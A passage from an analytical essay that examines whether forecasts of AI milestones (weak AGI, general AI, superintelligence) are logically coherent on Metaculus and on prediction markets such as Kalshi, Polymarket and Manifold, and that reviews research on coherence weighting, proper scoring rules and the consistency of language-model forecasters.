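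Coherence also doesn't make the latest forecasts plausible. They leave very little time between general AI and superintelligence. Taken together, they suggest that machines matching the best surgeons and athletes will probably arrive soon after a machine can assemble a model Ferrari and pass an adversarial Turing test. Some people believe this because they expect AI to speed up its own development, but it is a strong claim to draw from three questions that people mostly answer separately.

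### Different forecasters and old forecasts

In the latest figures, 357 people had answered the gap question, compared with about 1,800 for weak AGI and 1,900 for general AI. Even if all 357 had also forecast dates for both milestones, they would make up less than a fifth of the people who answered either milestone question.

A modest difference of opinion between forecasters would be enough to explain the current figures. If the people who answer the gap question expect general AI 10 months earlier than everyone else, and agree about weak AGI, their gap between the two dates is 28 months instead of 38. The difference would have to be 31 months to explain the case in the forum post, and about 10 years to explain the older complaint. People who choose to forecast superintelligence may well be more optimistic about AI than the average user, but a 10-year difference is hard to believe. Metaculus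 could settle this by comparing only the forecasts of people who answered all three questions.

The forecasts could also conflict if the date for general AI moves later and people don't update their answers to the gap question. The date moved from June 2036, as forecast in July 2022, to July 2043, as forecast that September, which could have created a seven-year discrepancy. But by the time the date had moved back to 2038, only about two years of that shift remained, so outdated answers explain little of the older complaint.

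Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that the date has more recently moved seven months closer, from April 2033 on February 26, 2026 to September 2032 on March 15. Forgetting to update the gap question after a move in this direction would hide a conflict rather than create one, so it can't explain the present 10-month discrepancy. The discrepancy could arise if some users shortened their gap forecasts but forgot to move their general AI dates earlier.

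The changes in 2025 are harder to attribute to forecasters thinking carefully and consistently about all three questions. Between early 2025 and July, the median for general AI moved about three years later, while weak AGI stayed in 2027. The wait for general AI had apparently grown, so one would expect the wait for superintelligence to grow too. Instead, the gap forecast fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 (283 forecasters) to 29.9 months by mid-2025 (320 forecasters). Medians can move in opposite directions without contradiction, but the simpler explanation is that the people revising one forecast weren't looking at the other.

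Metaculus forecasters have little reason to look for inconsistencies between questions. Almost all of them are unpaid, and they give more attention to questions in prize tournaments or about current news. In a forum post, one defender of the site conceded that it was full of "glaring inconsistencies", including AI questions that had stricter criteria than related questions but earlier medians. The defender argued that users could find and fix most of these if they had the time. Metaculus isn't a market, so nobody can make money there by trading one question against another, although a reply to the post suggested that there might be unexploited arbitrage opportunities.

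### Answering the title

Forecasters may also answer based on a question's title without reading its criteria. "Weakly general AI" sounds like a machine with roughly human intelligence, but the criteria are a conversation test, a pronoun test, a school exam and a video game. A system could pass all four and still be unable to do most office jobs, because none of the tests involves a long task.

The Decoder's article misreads the criteria for weak AGI. It describes a system that should manage all the tasks a typical college graduate can easily perform, and gives the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge as examples. But the criteria list only four tests, with a note that such a graduate could pass them. A forecaster who made the same mistake would be forecasting a far more capable machine.

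This mistake could produce the whole discrepancy if people make it more often on the gap question. Users who date weak AGI see the four tests in the question itself, but those who answer the gap question have to look up what "(weak) AGI" means in another question, and some probably don't. If they start from something closer to general AI, their 28 months run from November 2030 and put superintelligence in March 2033, after general AI. The same reading removes the conflicts created by the 26 months in the forum post and the 10 months in the older complaint.

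Misreading would also explain why the gap forecast didn't lengthen in 2025, when forecasters pushed back their date for general AI. A wait that starts at general AI needn't change when general AI is delayed. None of the other explanations accounts for both the 10-year discrepancy and this lack of movement, so misreading is probably an important cause, though this is still a guess about what forecasters had in mind. A new question about the gap from general AI to superintelligence would test it. If the median were close to the existing one, that would suggest forecasters pay little attention to where the wait begins.

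### Other linked questions

Barnett, in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked about a "superintelligent oracle", a machine that answers questions instead of acting in the world. A superintelligence that can do everything the best humans can should be able to serve as such an oracle, unless an oracle has to know more than any human does. The oracle should therefore come no later. In late 2024 it came first at all three published points. By late October 2025, the forecasts on Barnett's question and on casens's had crossed:

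| Months after weak AGI, late October 2025 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent oracle | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Superintelligent AI | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |

The weaker milestone reaches 75% two years after the stronger one. Both waits start from the same event, so the arithmetic of medians can't explain the reversal, and a single forecaster with these two curves would be incoherent. The difference in probability is small, though, because both curves are nearly flat that far out. At 135 months, the oracle is only a few percentage points short of 75%. Since 240 people had answered one question and 332 the other, slight differences between the two groups could easily have caused the reversal.

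General AI also has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, so the forecast date for passing that kind of test should be earlier. It was in October 2025, when the forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the forecast for general AI.

A question with far fewer forecasters is hard to reconcile with the others. It asked how many years after the "silver Turing test" somebody would develop an AGI system. In October 2025, its 41 forecasters had a median of 1.33 years, or about 16 months, with a 75% chance within 2.84 years. Weakly general AI requires passing a test of this kind, so the silver test can't come later than weakly general AI. The wait from the silver test to general AI should then be at least as long as the wait from weakly general AI to general AI, but the medians for those two milestones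 were 68 months apart at the time. If the 41 forecasters meant the AGI of the general AI question, they either disagreed sharply with the 1,800 people who had dated that milestone or hadn't compared the two questions.

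## Do prediction markets enforce the ordering?

Unlike Metaculus users, prediction market traders can make money when two forecasts conflict, and their trades should push the prices back into order.

### A trade that cannot lose

Suppose one contract pays $1 if AI reaches the stronger milestone before 2032, and another pays $1 if AI reaches the weaker one before 2032. The stronger costs 40 cents and the weaker 30, which violates the ordering constraint. A trader can buy the weaker for 30 cents and bet against the stronger. On most markets, betting against it means buying a NO share, which pays $1 if AI misses the milestone and costs about 60 cents when a YES share costs 40. The two shares together cost 90 cents:

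| Reached before 2032 | YES on the weaker pays | NO on the stronger pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | $0 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only the weaker | $1 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Both | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |

AI can't reach the stronger milestone without also reaching the weaker one. If the stronger contract costs more, a trader can therefore buy the weaker one, bet against the stronger one, and never lose. This trade, called arbitrage, raises the weaker contract's price and lowers the stronger one's until they meet. If they start at 30 and 40 cents, they could meet anywhere in that range, so arbitrage can restore the order without making either price accurate.

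Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, give the example of holding YES on a Republican winning the 2028 US presidential election and NO on J.D. Vance winning it. They say this pays exactly one dollar, but it pays two dollars if a different Republican wins.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, used bets like these to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. If someone considers 40 cents a fair price for the stronger contract and 30 cents for the weaker, and will buy or sell at those prices, an opponent can sell them the stronger and buy the weaker from them. That leaves them 10 cents down, and no outcome can win the money back. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against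 a person whose prices obey the rules of probability.

A market's two prices usually come from different people, who may each have consistent beliefs, and the arbitrageur then makes the 10 cents from the two of them combined. Reversed prices therefore mean that nobody has taken an available profit, but they don't show that any trader holds contradictory beliefs.

### Why traders may leave a violation alone

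The main obstacle for AI milestones is time. If neither milestone arrives, the trader in the example waits five years to turn 90 cents into a dollar, which is a return of

(1 / 0.90)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 2.1% a year

before fees. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated what traders demand for locking up money on Polymarket, a large real-money market. They looked at contracts whose outcome was practically certain but which hadn't paid out yet. For months, for example, a bet that Jesus Christ would not return in 2025 cost about 96 cents. The required return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on the method of estimation. At those rates, a dollar in five years is worth 72 to 86 cents today. Two contracts with a 2032 deadline could therefore be out of order by 14 cents, and perhaps by as much as 28, before pure arbitrage became worthwhile.

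Interest on the locked money raises the trader's return. Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-dated positions, and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, pays interest on collateral. With 4% interest, the trader would earn roughly 6% a year instead of 2.1%. The chance of a double payout also raises the expected return. A trader who gives the weaker milestone a 20% chance of arriving without the stronger one expects $1.20 for the 90 cents, or 5.9% a year before interest, though only the first dollar is guaranteed.

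Traders can more easily correct misordered prices when the contracts cover the same milestone with different deadlines. If "AGI before 2028" costs more than "AGI before 2032", a trader can buy NO on the first and YES on the second, which together cost less than a dollar. If AGI hasn't arrived when 2028 begins, the NO share pays a dollar and the trader still holds the YES share, which could pay another. If AGI arrives before 2028, the YES share pays. Either way, the trader receives the guaranteed dollar by around the earlier deadline.

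Trading costs use up part of the gap. On Futuur, a smaller platform, Gebele and Matthes found that fees often cancel out visible price differences. In a thin market, few shares are on offer at the quoted price, so a 10-cent gap may be worth only a few dollars in total. Profits on a play-money site have no value outside it, which is why *Semantic Non-Fungibility* leaves out Manifold.

The most serious risk is that the contracts aren't really nested, or that different people judge them. Kalshi settles bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport. A trader who took "above 30 degrees" to guarantee "above 29" could lose both halves of a bet placed across the two platforms. With AI milestones, one platform's judges might decide that a system is superintelligent while another's decide that it isn't yet AGI. Such a split decision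 adds a fourth row to the table above, in which both shares are worthless and the trader loses 90 cents. If the double payout is impossible, a 10% risk of this outcome cancels the expected profit.

### What traders did with other linked contracts

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) is the largest search for logical conflicts between Polymarket contracts. It covers 17,218 yes-or-no questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Since comparing every pair of markets was impractical, the team compared only those on the same topic with the same end date. They gave a language model the questions from both markets in a pair and had it list every combination of true and false answers that could occur. If one market has three possible outcomes and the other has four, a list of fewer than twelve combinations means that at least one outcome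 in one market rules out an outcome in the other.

For markets ending on the day of the 2024 US election, the model flagged 1,576 of 46,360 pairs as linked. An automatic check left 374, and the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. A separate search of 2,267 other pairs found none that met their definition. They then searched the trading records for users who had bought shares in both halves of a pair within about an hour, at prices that guaranteed a profit. These users had made about $95,000, compared with $39.6 million for all the types of arbitrage in the study. Almost all of that total came from mispricing within a single market, such as YES and NO shares that together cost less than a dollar.

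We can learn little about ordering constraints from the $95,000, because the definition excluded most of them. It required some outcomes of one market to occur exactly when some outcomes of the other do. For example, "the Democrat wins" is true exactly when one of the possible Democratic margins occurs. AGI and superintelligence would not qualify, since AGI can arrive without superintelligence. The rule about end dates also excluded pairs such as "before 2028" and "before 2030".

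The $39.6 million is also in doubt. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) counted only trades that they could tie to a specific way of collecting the profit, and found $291,424 in profit for the same twelve months. They left out conflicts between the YES and NO shares of one question because Polymarket keeps both in a single order book. In a week of data, they found only 20 mismatches between the two, all apparently data-feed glitches.

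Their main result supports the idea that waiting is what discourages arbitrage. When a Polymarket event has several mutually exclusive outcomes, a trader with NO shares on some of them can immediately exchange these for YES shares on the rest, plus cash if the NO shares cover two or more outcomes. No exchange exists in the other direction, so a trader who finds a full set of YES shares for less than a dollar has to hold them until the event is settled. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, prices were out of line 2,098 times in the direction without an exchange and 36 times in the direction with one. In an older version of Polymarket that had no exchange, violations were about equally common in both directions. AGI and superintelligence aren't mutually exclusive, so this exchange can't turn YES on one and NO on the other into a dollar before settlement.

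Prices for the same event can differ across platforms for most of a contract's life. *Semantic Non-Fungibility* matched over 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that these differences were typically 2 to 4% after trading costs, even when trading was heavy. A simulated trader who always bought the best available pair of contracts and held it to the end made 15 trades in 800 days and multiplied the starting money by 13. If traders leave such profits uncollected when the wait is under two months, they are unlikely to correct a small conflict between contracts that run until 2030.

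One of the paper's cases is a true ordering constraint. In 2024, Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump paid out if the major news networks called the election for him, while Kalshi's required him to be inaugurated. Gebele and Matthes treat inauguration as implying the network call. Before election night, the prices were about 3 cents apart on average and sometimes 7. The paper presents this as a guaranteed profit for anyone who bought YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi. That is correct only when Kalshi's contract cost more, and the reported spreads don't show which contract did.

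### Markets that keep the order automatically

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a design in which reversed prices can't occur. In a combinatorial market, traders don't set a separate price for each contract. An automated market maker assigns a probability to every possible combination of outcomes and calculates all the prices from these. For two nested milestones there are three combinations:

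| | Neither | Only the weaker | Both | Price of the weaker | Price of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a trade | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40 cents | 30 cents |
| After someone buys the stronger up to 50 cents | 43% | 7% | 50% | 57 cents | 50 cents |

The price of the weaker milestone is the sum of the last two combinations, so it can never be below the price of the stronger. The purchase also raised the weaker milestone's price by 17 cents, although nobody had traded that contract. In an ordinary market, the weaker contract would have stayed at 40 cents until somebody noticed and traded it.

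The difficulty is the number of combinations, which for the 39 single tasks in the AI Impacts survey would be 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, minus those that logic rules out. A single milestone with several dates is much simpler. A platform could sell shares in "AGI in 2027", "AGI in 2028" and so on, and add up their prices to get the chance of AGI by any year. Since no share can have a negative price, the total can't fall from one year to the next.

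### AGI and superintelligence contracts

The contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold are separate, so nothing in their design keeps them in order. These are the prices for three deadlines:

| Platform and date | What has to happen | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, around April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| Polymarket, late April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 16% | | |
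| Polymarket, early June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% | | |
| Manifold, April 2025 | Somebody creates and announces AGI | 11% | | 61% |
| Manifold, April 2025 | Somebody creates and announces superintelligence | 6% | 8% | 24% |

The prices are in the right order by date in every series. Kalshi's prices, which appear on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, rise with each deadline. Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* lists a superintelligence series whose ten prices also rise with each deadline, from 6% before 2027 to 59% before 2036. This kind of consistency is the easiest to achieve because traders see the deadlines next to one another.

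Manifold's prices are also in order, with superintelligence lower than AGI at both deadlines where both have a price. Its superintelligence must be "distinctly superior to the best human brains in every field", and its AGI, in *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, must be able to do any intellectual task that a person can. The first very nearly entails the second.

The low prices are still odd. If superintelligence entails AGI, then prices of 6% for superintelligence and 11% for AGI imply a 55% chance that superintelligence arrives before 2027 if AGI does. For 2030 the chance is only 39%, even though an early AGI would leave years for superintelligence to follow. Traders probably didn't believe this. Someone who thought the 6% should be 2% would have had to tie up 94 units of play money for over a year and a half to gain 6, so an inflated price for an unlikely event can easily persist.

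The OpenAI contracts depend on what the company says. Kalshi's rules require only that OpenAI announce that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the source. The company could announce AGI too early, or build it and call it something else. Because an announcement doesn't entail AGI, a trader can coherently pay more for "OpenAI announces AGI" than for "AGI exists".

If OpenAI announces AGI, then some company has announced AGI, and here the prices come closest to violating the ordering. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, showed the OpenAI contract at 16% in late April 2026. Six days earlier, Kalshi's contract covering any company had cost 13 to 14 cents. Because the prices are from different days, it's unclear whether anybody could have traded at both. Even if somebody could, buying "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket would have cost 97 or 98 cents and paid a dollar about eight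 months later, a return of 3 to 5% a year before fees.

The trader would also have depended on two sets of judges. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which only approved participants can propose an answer for this contract, and holders of a digital token vote on it if a dispute goes far enough. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, the contract relies on a consensus of reporting and has no rule for sources that disagree. If an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, Polymarket might count it as an announcement and Kalshi might not.

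Around March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave OpenAI a 12% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, Anthropic and xAI 11% each, and Google DeepMind 10%. The chance that at least one of them would do so can't be below 12%, and it would be 37% if the four decisions were independent. Kalshi's 13 to 14% for any company is above that minimum, but it fits Manifold's prices only if nearly all the companies would announce AGI together or none would. More likely, few people had thought about the four prices, since the Manifold market had attracted very little trading.

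Another pair only appears reversed because its dates and criteria differ. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* requires expert-level performance in at least five domains, which is easier than performing every intellectual task. It stood at 50% around May 2026, with only about 300 units of play money staked, while the harder version had stood at 61% a year earlier. The easier contract also requires a public demonstration, which the harder one doesn't.

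None of these prices violates the ordering, which would require a stronger milestone to cost more than a weaker one at the same moment, under criteria that were actually nested. Arbitrage may not be the reason, since most nested contracts were priced far enough apart that traders had nothing to correct.

At least one market's creator has planned for judges who violate the ordering. The market, on Manifold, is about whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, and monthly polls of the site's users decide whether each has arrived. Under its rules, the market resolves to YES if the superintelligence poll gets a majority before the AGI poll does, which the rules call "a contradiction".

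## Are coherent forecasters more accurate, and can incoherent forecasts be repaired?

Anyone can improve an incoherent forecast without knowing anything about AI, much as a trader can profit from reversed prices without knowing which price is wrong.

### A better score in every outcome

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Like the logarithmic score on Metaculus, the Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

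Suppose a forecaster gives the stronger of two milestones a 50% chance by 2040 and the weaker one only 10%. Moving both to 30% lowers the total penalty whatever happens:

| By 2040, AI has reached | Penalty for 50% and 10% | Penalty for 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Only the weaker | 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| Both | 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

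Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. Coherent forecasts have no such replacement, so changing them always risks a worse score. The theorem is similar to the Dutch book argument but concerns accuracy instead of bets. They assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate forecasts, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker conditions are enough.

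The proof can be drawn in a square, with the probability of the stronger milestone along one side and that of the weaker along the other. Each pair of forecasts is a point in the square, and each outcome is a corner. The three possible outcomes form a triangle, which contains exactly the coherent forecasts. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. Moving a point from outside the triangle to the nearest point inside it brings it closer to all three corners and lowers the penalty by at least the square of the distance moved. Here the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the gain in the first and last rows of the table.

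The square's fourth corner stands for reaching the stronger milestone without the weaker one. If that outcome is possible, the change can make the forecast's score worse, because it raises the penalty in that corner from 0.26 to 0.58. The guarantee therefore depends on the ordering constraint being true. It holds for surgery and FAOL, but it holds for HLMI and FAOL only if mastering every task also means mastering every occupation.

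### Coherent and wrong

The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast beats an incoherent one, but not every coherent forecast does. Someone who gives both milestones a 0% chance is coherent, but if AI reaches both, their penalty is 2, almost twice the penalty for the incoherent 50% and 10%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives another example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A person who answers 50% to everything also satisfies every ordering constraint.

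Whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate is therefore a question for experiments.

### Giving coherent people more weight

One way to test whether coherent forecasters are more accurate is to give them more weight in a group's average and see whether the average improves. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) did this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* with 58 psychology students, who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. To be coherent, a student's probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin had to add up to the probability that it was one of them.

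For each student, the team found the nearest coherent set of answers and measured its distance from the original answers. They then averaged the corrected answers, giving more weight to students who had needed less correction. This weighted average was up to 30% more accurate than a plain average.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalyzed the data with several weighting formulas. One of them gives each person the weight

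w = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance to the nearest coherent answers and β sets how harshly to treat incoherence. For the forecaster who answered 50% and 10%, d is √0.08, or about 0.28. With β = 10, the weight is about 0.06, so this person counts about a seventeenth as much as someone who is fully coherent. Collins and colleagues corrected everyone's answers before comparing the averages, so that any remaining gain had to come from the weights. In the best of the many combinations they tried, the average error fell by 21.4%.

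Their explanation is that coherence reveals who knows the answer. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without trying, while a guesser has to remember what they said about Armstrong when they get to Aldrin. The weighting worked better when at least 60 other questions separated related statements than when the statements came one after another, because guessers can easily make neighboring answers agree. The weighting can't detect people who are confidently wrong, since their answers are coherent too. A student's coherence on other topics also helped little in deciding how much to trust them on this one.

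This limits how much coherence weighting could improve forecasts from the AI Impacts survey. The FAOL group dated the automation of single occupations and of all occupations in consecutive questions, so consistent answers would be weak evidence that a respondent knows more than the others, as with the students' neighboring statements.

Coherence weighting has also worked on real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied it to nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting the estimates by credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than correcting the estimates for incoherence without weights.

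Tests of general skill with probability are more promising for questions about AI because they don't depend on knowing a particular topic. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced a questionnaire on the rules of probability, including the rule that a cumulative forecast can't fall. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people with higher scores on the questionnaire made better forecasts, and these scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the team measured.

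The largest gains come from tasks whose right answers can be calculated using the rules of probability. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistics about four tribes and asked how likely a detained man was to belong to each. Making each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%. Averaging accounts for part of this reduction, and the analysts could in principle have calculated the answer from the statistics they had, whereas nobody can calculate the date of HLMI.

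### Tests on AI forecasters

AI systems are convenient to test for coherence because they can answer thousands of related questions without remembering their earlier answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on ten rules of probability, including the ordering constraint. They treated a model's probabilities as market prices and calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make. A model failed a check if this profit was at least as large as a trader could make from a model that gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the ordering check on 27% of question pairs based on forecasting sites and 18% of those based on news articles.

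The more consistent models were also more accurate, but the strength of the relationship depended on the rule. These are the correlations between a model's errors on each test and its Brier score:

| Test | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering constraint | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
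| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam, which was unrelated to forecasting, predicted accuracy slightly better than the ordering check did. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, much of the relationship between coherence and accuracy may therefore exist because better models are better at both. The conditional check predicted accuracy best. It requires, for example, that the chance of HLMI by 2050, multiplied by the chance of superintelligence by 2080 if HLMI arrives by 2050, equal the chance that both happen. A forecaster is much less likely to satisfy that by accident than to put two probabilities in the right order.

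Later studies found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges. Rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, but the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The least coherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

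The most coherent model's remaining incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in one prompt instead of one at a time. Similarly, researchers in the survey kept milestones in order when the related questions were on the same page. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, an earlier benchmark, also found that most models did very well on chains of outcomes in which each implies the next, but such a test can't help identify which forecasters to trust if nearly all of them pass it.

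In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, FutureSearch, which develops AI forecasters, had a model look for forecasts that are logically compatible but make no sense together. For example, an 8% chance that Russia invades some European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria obey the ordering constraint, but they imply that an invasion would very likely include Austria. Manifold's low prices for AGI and superintelligence had a milder form of this problem. Among nine AI forecasters, those that needed fewer corrections tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.85). However, because a model decided what made sense, the measure may partly reflect how closely each forecaster agreed with that model.

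### Whether corrections made AI forecasts better

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers to remove conflicts. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they were based on, but not reliably on other rules, and didn't reliably improve its accuracy. The researchers tried this with only three of the ten rules, and the ordering constraint wasn't one of them.

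The most informative experiment is by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast 1,587 questions, along with related questions that a language model had generated. They then compared several ways of improving the forecasts, including a smaller model that they had trained to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the probabilities:

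| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Trained model without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
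| Trained model without related questions | −8.9% | −50% |

The two methods that removed every violation were among the worst for accuracy, and one made the forecasts less accurate than before. Yuan and colleagues emphasize that their method improves both consistency and accuracy, but the last two rows suggest that consistency had little to do with the gain in accuracy. The trained model improved accuracy by about as much without any reward for consistency, or without seeing the related questions, though it did need the reasoning behind the forecasts.

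These weak results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only a lower total penalty across all the related questions. Both teams scored only the original questions, and a correction can make an individual forecast worse. In the example with two milestones, if AI reaches both, moving the stronger from 50% to 30% raises its penalty from 0.25 to 0.49. The total still falls because the weaker milestone's penalty drops by more, from 0.81 to 0.49.

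FutureSearch had more success with its common-sense corrections, which lowered the average Brier score of each of the nine forecasters. Only four of the improvements were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.0031. The least consistent forecasters tended to improve the most.

### How to repair two curves

The same method works for cumulative forecasts. The method replaces the two milestones' probabilities with their average in any year when the stronger milestone's is higher, and leaves other years unchanged. Since neither original curve falls over time, the repaired curves can't fall either, so they are still proper cumulative forecasts.

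An analyst who trusts one forecast more can use a weighted average instead. This invented example shows the effect:

| | Weaker | Stronger | Both, with equal trust | Both, trusting the stronger's curve three times as much | Both, trusting the weaker's curve three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 15% | 10% | No change | No change | No change |
| By 2045 | 30% | 50% | 40% | 45% | 35% |
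| By 2055 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| By 2065 | 50% | 66% | 58% | 62% | 54% |
| By 2095 | 90% | 80% | No change | No change | No change |
| Median year | 2065 | 2045 | 2055 | 2050 | 2061 |

All three repairs are coherent, and the two curves give no reason to prefer one. The 2045 and 2065 medians can't both be right, but we can't tell from the conflict whether the forecaster was too optimistic about the stronger milestone or too pessimistic about the weaker one. Likewise, if HLMI entails FAOL, pooling the survey's answers gives a date between 2047 and 2116, depending on how much the analyst trusts each question.

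Yuan and colleagues make the same point with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it worse.

Equal trust has the advantage of keeping the guarantee of a better Brier score, whereas unequal trust can worsen the score if it favors the less accurate answer. For the forecaster who gave the stronger milestone 50% and the weaker 10%, trusting the 50% three times as much moves both to 40%, and if AI reaches neither milestone, the penalty rises from 0.26 to 0.32. Trusting the 10% three times as much moves both to 20%, and if AI reaches both, the penalty rises from 1.06 to 1.28.

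Even with equal trust in both forecasts, the repaired value depends on how distance is measured. The Brier score leads to 30% for both milestones, but the logarithmic score leads to 25%, because a move away from 10% counts as larger under that score than an equal move away from 50%. Under the Brier score, any shared value from 28% to 36% would beat the original pair in every outcome, so the theorem leaves the analyst to choose among a range of repairs. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proposes a distance based on information theory for merging conflicting expert forecasts.

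With three or more nested milestones, one round of averaging may not be enough to repair a forecast. The probabilities should never decrease from the strongest milestone to the weakest, but suppose a forecaster gives 50%, 10% and 20%. Averaging the first two gives 30%, 30% and 20%, which is still out of order. Averaging all three gives about 27% for each.

Repairing people's forecasts before combining them can also give a different result from repairing them afterward. Suppose one person gives the stronger milestone 50% and the weaker 10%, while another gives them 10% and 50%. The averages are 30% for both, which needs no repair. If the first person's answers are repaired to 30% each before averaging, the averages are 20% for the stronger milestone and 40% for the weaker. In the AI Impacts survey, nobody dated both HLMI and FAOL, so analysts can repair only the averages.

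### From months to decades

Nearly all of this evidence comes from trivia, calculations and forecasts that resolved within days or months. The best explanation of why coherence weighting works is that people who know an answer, such as who first walked on the Moon, give coherent responses, so the weighting favors them. This explanation applies much less to milestones decades away, because nobody knows when machines will be able to do every job.

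FutureSearch argues that consistency is the best available signal of accuracy on distant questions, because individually reasonable forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if they all err in a coordinated direction. Such errors may be rare when the questions cover elections, wars and share prices, but they are easy to imagine for AI milestones, which all depend on how fast AI improves. A researcher who underestimated the pace of progress in 2023 could have dated theorem proving, the Millennium Prize problem and HLMI too late while still putting them in a logical order.

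Researchers can measure the coherence of long-range forecasts immediately, but they can't measure accuracy until the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, and found incoherence of 0.007 to 0.008 on their scale for all three. The figure for the next day was 0.002, though the wording of the questions also differed. Nobody can yet score the ten-year forecasts for accuracy, and FutureSearch points out that testing today's models on old ten-year questions wouldn't help, because their training data already contains the outcomes.

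Results for human forecasters over a few years are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters might have been expected to do better, since they outperformed other forecasters on tests of coherence in research cited by Collins and colleagues. Perhaps the specialists' knowledge made up for weaker forecasting skills. These three years of results gave little reason to prefer one group's forecasts for the rest of the century.

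Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that resolve in or before 2028. Once the questions resolve, anyone who has kept several models' early answers can test whether the more consistent models were also more accurate at forecasting three or four years ahead, a somewhat longer period than in earlier tests.

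## How much weight should these forecasts keep?

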